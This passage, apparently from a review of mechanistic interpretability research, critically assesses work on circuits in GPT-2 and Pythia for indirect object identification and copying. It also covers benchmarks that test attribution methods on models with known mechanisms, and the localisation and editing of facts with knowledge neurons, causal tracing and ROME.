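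Different circuits can also do equally well partly because the measure is lenient. A circuit scores 100% if it always ranks "Mary" above "John", regardless of its predictions for other tokens. Chen and colleagues tried another mask-training method with two measures. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the method only had to preserve the choice between the names, and by 34.0% when it had to preserve the model's predictions for all tokens.

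ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and also compares full predictions, produced circuits that overlapped even more. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When they replaced the removed edges with values from corrupted inputs, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. The order of heads within a layer has no meaning, so this is a real instability, but about half of each circuit stayed the same.

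### Twenty circuits and their common core

Chen and colleagues then extracted 20 IOI circuits with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they covered 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. In a similar experiment on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the 20 circuits shared 39 edges, though their average accuracy was only about 80%. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking set of shared edges as evidence that the model has no common core for the task.

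The evidence also suggests that the 20 circuits are at least partly the same. The number of edges common to all the circuits can only fall or stay the same as more circuits are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. These circuits share 11, which performed the task with more than 90% accuracy when Chen and colleagues ran them alone. Each of the 20 circuits therefore contains the same small working circuit. They differ mainly in their other 900 or so edges, and the overlap score counts every edge equally, however little it contributes to the task.

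### Why the model fails without circuit A

When A is removed, the model's accuracy falls to 46%. This is puzzling because B can do the task alone, and removing A removes only 96 of B's edges, leaving the other 1,193 (93%).

B may need some of the 96 shared edges. If a signal has to pass through one missing edge, the other 1,193 can't make up for it. A and B would then be two versions of a circuit with a common bottleneck rather than two independent ways to do the task.

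Interference from other edges is another possible explanation. B scored 100% with every other edge set to zero, but removing A leaves about 30,000 edges outside both circuits active. Many of these carry abnormal values because the components that feed them have lost some of their input, and they may drown out what is left of B. Running B's remaining 1,193 edges alone, or removing A except for the shared edges, could distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues report neither experiment.

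The search also makes this failure more likely, because its completeness term rewards circuits whose removal disables the rest of the model. If many circuits can do the task alone, the search will favour those that include any edges the rest of the model depends on. The drop to 46% therefore partly results from how the researchers selected the circuits, and is weak evidence that the intact model relies on A as a whole.

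Backup heads become important only after another component is removed. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because several are active during normal operation. But their sufficiency test switches off everything outside the circuit, including the components that a backup would replace, so a circuit made largely of backups could pass. Showing that the intact model uses both A and B would require measuring what each contributes while the other is working.

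### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still works. They found three edges that form a single chain:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

This chain alone is 86.7% accurate. The researchers then removed its edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
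| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but it is hard to understand why removing two edges does so much more harm than removing one. It would make sense if the edges were three parallel routes and the model needed any two of them. In a chain, though, cutting one link stops everything that flows along it. A second cut could do further harm by another route, since the first MLP block feeds many later components and head 10.7 also feeds the last layer, but it would be strange for removing each of the three pairs to do almost exactly the same harm. Chen and colleagues offer no explanation in the main text or in the appendices on their methods and results. One appendix describes the edges shared by all the circuits as possibly "essentially indispensable", which conflicts with the main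 text.

An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without these edges, the model ranks the wrong name above the right one more than two thirds of the time, so it must still have information that distinguishes the two names. The experiment needs independent replication before anyone relies on it as evidence of redundancy.

A minimal circuit for this task that runs through head 10.7 alone gets 87% of the answers right. This is odd, because head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found working against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues later found in *Copy Suppression* (2024) that the head does something similar in text of all kinds. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely.

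The missing edges may explain this. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key inputs receive nothing, so its attention can't depend on the words and has to be even across the sentence. In the usual IOI example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it will lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", and "Mary" will end up with the higher logit.

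On this explanation, the isolated circuit picks the name that occurs less often. Chen and colleagues do not propose or test this, but it would be easy to test. If a sentence mentions Mary a second time, the circuit's accuracy should fall to about chance. When Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, intact GPT-2 small usually still ranked the right name higher. If the explanation is right, the circuit is sufficient for the task but solves it differently from the intact model. The same head helps to produce the right answer in the isolated circuit and opposes it in the intact model.

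The larger circuits may owe some of their accuracy to the same effect, because all 20 contain the three edges. Removing these edges reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But the larger circuits may also feed the head's query and key inputs, so they may not work by counting names.

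Chen and colleagues reply that the three edges matter only if one treats IOI as a single task. They divided the sentences by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each group that lack the three edges. But this division makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit that always picks the first name would score 100% on the first group without detecting which name occurs twice. The circuits found on a single group may therefore do a simpler task, so the result doesn't show that the model could identify the indirect object without the three edges.

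### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a counting argument that models should contain several accurate circuits with little overlap. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Twenty edges can form 15,504 different circuits of five edges. If no edge changes a given logit by more than 1, each circuit changes it by between −5 and 5. Dividing this range into 1,000 bins of width 0.01 puts at least 16 circuits in one bin, so their effects on the logit differ by at most 0.01.

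A bin is certain to contain two circuits with little overlap if it contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them. Finally, a circuit gives the same answer as the intact model if it changes every logit by less than half the margin by which the model's preferred token leads.

Some of the assumptions do much of the work:

- **Fixed contributions.** The proof estimates what each edge contributes from small changes to the intact model. The circuits in the experiments lack about 96% of the edges, which is not a small change.
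- **Closeness to the model.** The counting shows that two circuits resemble each other, but both might give the same wrong answer. The proof assumes that each of them stays close to the intact model.
- **Enough circuits.** The two circuits have to agree on every test sentence, and each sentence multiplies the number of bins. With two sentences, the example would have about a million bins for 15,504 circuits, and the counting would guarantee nothing.

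The third condition is hard for a real model to meet. The proof counts the output of each head and each MLP block as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. But 100 sentences with only three bins each give more than 5 × 10⁴⁷ bins. Many of these would stay empty, because effects on similar sentences are probably correlated, but Chen and colleagues never check the condition numerically. The formal statement of the theorem assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists. The case for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small therefore rests on the circuits the researchers found.

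### Different edges, same function

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task that stays the same while the words change. The input is five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers built a separate set of sequences for each of four word-frequency bands, plus a control set that followed the natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

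The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four biggest models. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

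To test this conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions and added the edges it had selected for only one band. If these extra edges were specialised, they should help mainly with the band they came from. The measure is

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own band

Transfer efficiency is the accuracy that the extra edges add on other bands, as a percentage of what they add on their own band. It ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. In the largest model, edges that ACDC selected only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Only 1% to 2% of the extra edges reappeared in all three runs on the same band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

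Swapping activations between bands also gave evidence for a common mechanism. So did a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, where circuits again differed in structure but transferred broadly.

Finding no difference would mean little if the tests couldn't detect one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The circuit tests then found differences in structure and function, so they can detect separate mechanisms when these are clear enough.

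The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges that the common-word circuits use. The asymmetry did not appear in the agreement task, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Their tests don't cover specialisation at particular token positions or among the features within a component.

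### The same model, contradictory statements

Mahale (August 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which examines whether circuits could serve as evidence for a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a provider used a circuit for this purpose, a second analyst with the same model and tools should arrive at a compatible description.

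Mahale extracted circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The settings covered the scoring method, the type of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the output measure, the size threshold and the choice of prompts. In about half the combinations, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a short statement about which layers the circuit mostly used and how many components it had.

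Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the output measure, the most influential setting, reduced this to 59.4%. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement should be considered fit for filing only if most defensible settings lead to it, and the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%.

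Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a third of them had only 10. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement. That statement must have been the one about early layers, because no other statement about many components was common enough. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore probably mostly between very large circuits and very small ones. Agreement among the largest circuits means little, since random sets of that size also produced a single statement.

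When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. The circuits therefore contain some information about location, but analysts who agreed on the size would still contradict each other in more than a quarter of cases.

This preprint has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes selective reporting less likely, and plans to repeat the experiment on a Pythia model. The exact percentages depend on the grid of settings and the program that writes the statements.

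### How both results can hold

Mahale also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether two circuits get the same sentences right. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.015. Mahale takes this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

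But kappa says little about circuits that are nearly always right. Suppose that two circuits are each 95% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

They agree on 90.5% of the sentences, but kappa is 0 because chance alone would produce this much agreement. Mahale's most accurate circuits are close to this case, with about 95% accuracy and 92% agreement. Their low kappa shows that they rarely make their few mistakes on the same sentences, but they could still get the other answers by the same method. The least accurate circuits score 51%, about the same as guessing, so they hardly perform the task and have no common function to detect.

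The two papers also selected their circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and one measure, chose a threshold for each model that balanced size against fidelity, and varied only the words. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale varied the method, the measure and the size, and included many circuits that barely do the task. Quite possibly, most circuits that perform a task well share a mechanism, and the settings determine whether a circuit performs it well and which of its edges the analyst sees.

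Two circuits can also share a mechanism and still lead to different claims about layers, because those claims describe which edges were selected rather than what the edges compute. A researcher reporting a location should therefore extract the circuit several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 points. Before attributing different mechanisms to two circuits, the researcher should run each circuit on the other's inputs, using only that circuit's edges.

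## Checking the methods on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers usually check a new attribution method against an older one, or against a circuit that someone found by hand. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of check circular, because it measures only whether two methods agree. The second kind is little better if the circuit has mistakes. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced each component's activation in GPT-2 small, in turn, with its activation on another indirect object identification (IOI) sentence. Some components outside the published IOI circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. A method that ranked these components correctly would score worse when checked against that circuit.

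Alternatively, researchers can choose a model's mechanism in advance and then test whether the method finds it.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP block. The other selects positions and averages their values, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

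For example, one program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, an MLP block writes 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To build the model, the compiler works out which values each variable can take, makes a block for each instruction, places each block after those it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. This model's stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. The first attention layer and the last MLP block do nothing, so a method that credits either is wrong.

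Lindner and colleagues proposed such models as a test for interpretability methods but left the testing to others.

### Built-in circuits compared with discovered ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared two compiled circuits with four that researchers had discovered in trained models. They used three strict statistical tests:

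- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone scores higher than the full model on about half of the inputs (40% to 60%), as it would if the differences between them were chance.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the model's score on an input is unrelated to the intact model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

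| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" tokens (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

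The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none and contained unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

These verdicts are rather crude. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails the equivalence test, however small the difference, because it never outscores the model. Passing a test means only that the data did not rule out the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests. Both circuits from GPT-2 small are still far from arbitrary, since in a more lenient test they matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

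The failures may occur because the published circuits poorly describe what GPT-2 does, or because GPT-2 doesn't have a small, separate circuit for these tasks. The compiled models can't show which explanation is right, because their designers gave each of them exactly one circuit.

### Circuits trained into a network

Compiled models are also unlike trained ones in that most of their weights are zero. To get more realistic models, Gupta and colleagues trained networks to follow a given circuit. (This is not the group that removed retrieval heads from the Pythia models.) They assign each step of the circuit to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer with three objectives:

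- It should give the right answers.
- If the researchers swap in a component's activation from another input, the output should change exactly as the circuit predicts.
- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output should stay the same.

The last objective is their addition to an older training method. Without it, components outside the circuit affected the answers. Training continued until the models met all three objectives on every validation example. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit.

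Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the models. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked the true circuit's edges above the others. The table compares ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, with the other four. The middle column gives the probability that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
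|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Learned mask over components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison based mainly on hand-made circuits found no clear difference between ACDC and masks over components, so testing on models with known mechanisms helped to separate the methods. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 models doesn't show that.

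EAP may have done poorly partly because of how these models were made. Their gradients were very small, perhaps because the models had learned their tasks perfectly. A method that multiplies by the gradient at a single point will do badly in such a model even if it does well elsewhere.

The "known" circuit is also known only for one kind of intervention, swapping activations. The training penalises a component outside the circuit if swapping its activation changes the output, but the component can still add a constant that the model needs. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, swapping the activations of components outside the circuit had no effect, but setting the typical one to zero changed the output in 75% of cases. Yavuz's capital-city neurons behaved in the same way. A researcher who scored components by zeroing them would therefore find many important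 ones outside this circuit, and that result wouldn't clearly be wrong.

The true circuit also isn't always sufficient to perform the task. The training changed one outside component at a time, so it didn't train the models to work without all of them at once. When Gupta and colleagues set every outside component to its average, accuracy was 63% to 100% on the tasks with discrete answers and 53% on the bracket task. For later models, they changed a random half of the outside components at once, which makes the network less likely to develop backups.

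### Text written into chosen weights

The two approaches above use small models that do one thing. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) instead added known content to pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could identify those neurons.

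The researchers also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, including famous quotations, poems and software licences. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so the researchers set the neurons each method identified to zero and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly. If a method is good, zeroing the neurons it identifies should erase the target passage without affecting the others.

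The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. For the injected sentences, 0.1% of neurons stored the sentence, and each method selected 0.1% of neurons. For the natural passages, the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | How it scores a neuron | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
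|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learned mask with values pushed towards 0 or 1 | 47.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | Learned mask with values in between | 35.4% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-out | Loss from zeroing that neuron alone | 14.3% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged from zero to the actual activation | 13.8% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | Activation times the length of the output vector | 7.5% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
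| Random | None | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every method did far better than chance, but even the best one missed more than half of the injected neurons. When it selected five times as many neurons, it found 68% of the injected ones in GPT-2 XL and between 82% and 94% in the other three models, but at least four in five of its selections were wrong. The gradient method's results also varied widely between models. It found 53.5% of the injected neurons in GPT-2 small, nearly four times the share it found in GPT-2 XL.

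The deletion and injection tests ranked the methods in broadly the same order. This agreement matters because the deletion test alone might favour learned masks. Masks are trained to find which neurons the model can do without when their activations are scaled towards zero, and the deletion test then sets neurons to zero. But learned masks also ranked first on the injection test, which involves no deletion. Chang and colleagues think this is because masks are learned over many neurons together, while the other methods score each one separately.

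Some of the misses may not be real errors, because some of the neurons the researchers trained may not contribute to the sentence. Some of the false alarms may not be errors either, since the model also uses neurons the researchers didn't train to produce grammatical English. The test measures whether a method can find where someone wrote new information, which is narrower than finding everything the model uses to recite it.

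On natural text, removing the neurons identified for one postal address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and removing those for one literary passage damaged its recall of others. Either the methods can't isolate the neurons for a single passage, or the model stores related passages in shared neurons. We can't determine which from this experiment because we don't know where the model stores each passage.

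### Data confined to chosen parameters

Chang and colleagues froze most of the model and trained a separate copy for each sentence, which is unlike normal training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control where a network learns something during training. Each piece of data comes with a mask over the gradients that determines which parts of the network can learn from it.

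Boglioni and colleagues applied this idea to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. From an existing dataset of fictional people, they took 1,200 profiles with email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and divided them into six groups. Training on a group's data could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen separately for each group, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups, and checked which weights changed.

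None of these methods changed the correct weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, their best AUC was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

This is weak evidence about attribution scores. One of the three unlearning methods chose modules by their gradients. Another edited layers that earlier work had identified by causal tracing, a form of patching, but Boglioni and colleagues didn't run causal tracing on their own models. The design also means that only a method that distinguishes single weights could score well. Because the masks are random, the three groups' data occupy about 15% of the eligible weights in every layer, so choosing one layer over another doesn't help.

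### A public benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing methods on the same models and tasks. It covers indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four ordinary models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A fifth model has a known IOI circuit trained into it, following InterpBench. The benchmark can score the edges a method selects as right or wrong only for this fifth model.

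For the ordinary models, it scores how well a circuit works alone when activations from a second input replace everything else:

faithfulness = (margin of the circuit − margin of the empty circuit) ÷ (margin of the full model − margin of the empty circuit)

Faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The benchmark measures it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One score is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and the other is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. The two scores can disagree, because a circuit without the negative name movers might have a faithfulness of 1.2, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

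Averaging scores over circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary size threshold but gives most of the weight to large circuits. In Mueller and colleagues' definition, four fifths of the weight in each score goes to circuits with more than 20% of the edges, while localisation claims are usually about much smaller circuits.

In the benchmark's original results, attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. The second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given concept. The test changes the part the method picks and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best on this track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

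Later entries improved on both tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable contributions improved circuit finding. Matryoshka Attribution took the lead in 2026. These entries find circuits that work better under the benchmark's own ablation, which is progress on sufficiency. Better results imply a circuit closer to the true one only for the one model whose true circuit is known.

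On the second track, the 2025 gains came from nonlinear methods. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible nonlinear maps can also succeed on untrained networks, so these methods' scores should be compared with their scores on an untrained copy of the model.

### Models trained with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the mechanism easier to find without choosing it in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights were forced to be zero, so each component connects to only a few others. They then pruned each model to find a minimal circuit for each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text about as well.

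The pruned circuits could do the tasks alone, so they were sufficient. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuit's components, a tiny fraction of the model, and performance collapsed. When a circuit passes both tests, a second circuit that could take over is much less likely than when the circuit has been tested only in isolation.

Still, nobody wrote these circuits into the models, so there is no independently known circuit to compare them with. The evidence that they are correct comes from pruning and ablation, and from the fact that people can understand what is left.

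### From built models to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case test, meaning that methods that fail on such simple models won't work on large ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but EAP's problem with tiny gradients shows that a method can fail for reasons specific to the test. Success on the benchmark is even weaker evidence of how a method will perform on large models, because the designers removed most of what makes ordinary models difficult.

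A network that does a single task can't be used to test whether a method distinguishes that task from others. This matters because Li and Subramani found that ordinary models use many of the same heads and MLP blocks for unrelated tasks. Injecting sentences into a randomly chosen set of neurons is a more realistic test, since the rest of the model keeps its other functions. But those neurons, trained on one sentence at a time, may be easier to pick out than whatever arrangement normal training produces.

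InterpBench's models also differ from GPT-2 small in redundancy. Their strict training penalizes any second route to the answer, whereas GPT-2 small has backup name movers. If a model has several routes, it may have no single true circuit, in which case a method's score for recovering one would mean little.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have a meaning that people can state and check, far more than in dense models. The same researchers point out that one weight in an ordinary model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. The training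 requires text prediction to keep working when a computation switches between the two models partway through. This links the models' activations, but the dense model could still compute its activations in a more complicated way.

The check by Chang and colleagues is probably the most useful of these for someone making a localisation claim about an ordinary model, because it tests the method on a copy of that model. Before attributing a fact to a few neurons, the researcher can write a similar fact into known neurons of the copy and see how many of them the method finds. If it finds 14%, as integrated gradients did in GPT-2 XL, its answer for the natural fact deserves little trust. If it finds nearly all of them, the method can detect a fact stored in a few neurons, but the natural fact may not be stored that way.

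## Whether knowing the location helps to change the function

Someone who wants to correct or delete a fact in a model would like to know where the model stores it. Editing also tests localisation claims. If a fact is stored in one place, an edit there should change it and should work better than an edit elsewhere. Researchers have often checked only that the edit works, which is weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

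### A few neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that BERT expresses each fact through a few "knowledge neurons". They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to score each MLP neuron's contribution to the probability of "Dublin". To filter out neurons that respond to the wording, they kept only those that scored highly on most of the prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the number is small partly because they had adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

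Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The neurons were also much more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer than on texts that mentioned only the subject. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, by contrast, had nearly the same activations on every question. But a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.64, so the right answer is still the most likely one.

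Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on the grammatical choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". They found one BERT neuron for the singular and one for the plural, so the method localises grammar as readily as it localises facts. Setting these neurons to zero changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

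Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although that word is more common before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge. Whether or not these patterns are knowledge, the edits' weak effects show that the neurons contribute to the answer but the rest of the model largely determines it.

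### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally, store its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run the model again. It now has little information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
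3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored state at one layer and one token. Let the later layers recompute, and record how far the probability recovers.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where a clean state helps most.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them.

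Meng and colleagues then restored states at the subject's last token while holding the MLP blocks there at their noisy values. Restoring an early state no longer helped, so early states act through the later MLP blocks. Restoring an early state still helped when they held the attention outputs at their noisy values instead. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

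### Rewriting a fact in one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by changing one weight matrix. It treats the second half of an MLP block as a memory. The list of neuron activations is a key, k, and the matrix W turns it into the block's output, the value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of texts that end with this name.
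2. Find a new value, v\*, by gradient descent. If the block outputs v\* at that token, the model should answer "Paris", but its predictions after "Space Needle is a" should hardly change.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\* while disturbing the block's other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. When the key is k\*, the added term equals v\* − Wk\*, so the output becomes v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector multiplied by a ratio:

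leakage = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If another tower's key has a ratio of 0.3, its output moves by 30% of the change intended for the Space Needle. The edit leaves another subject's output nearly unchanged only if that subject's ratio is close to zero.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures give the share of cases in which the new answer became more likely than the true one. The last column gives the share of cases in which the true answer remained more likely for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

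| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased statement | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME, its method for editing facts, at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those around layer 18 generalised best to rephrased statements. That layer is within the range where causal tracing had found strong effects. The paper took this as confirmation that it had found where the model stores facts.

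Niu and colleagues showed how narrow these edits can be. After ROME made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. The block may still hold the link from "Canada" to "Ottawa", but it doesn't hold everything the model would need to treat the capital of Canada as a single fact.

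### Tracing effects and edit success

The match that Meng and colleagues found was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the match also holds for single facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better on the first fact.

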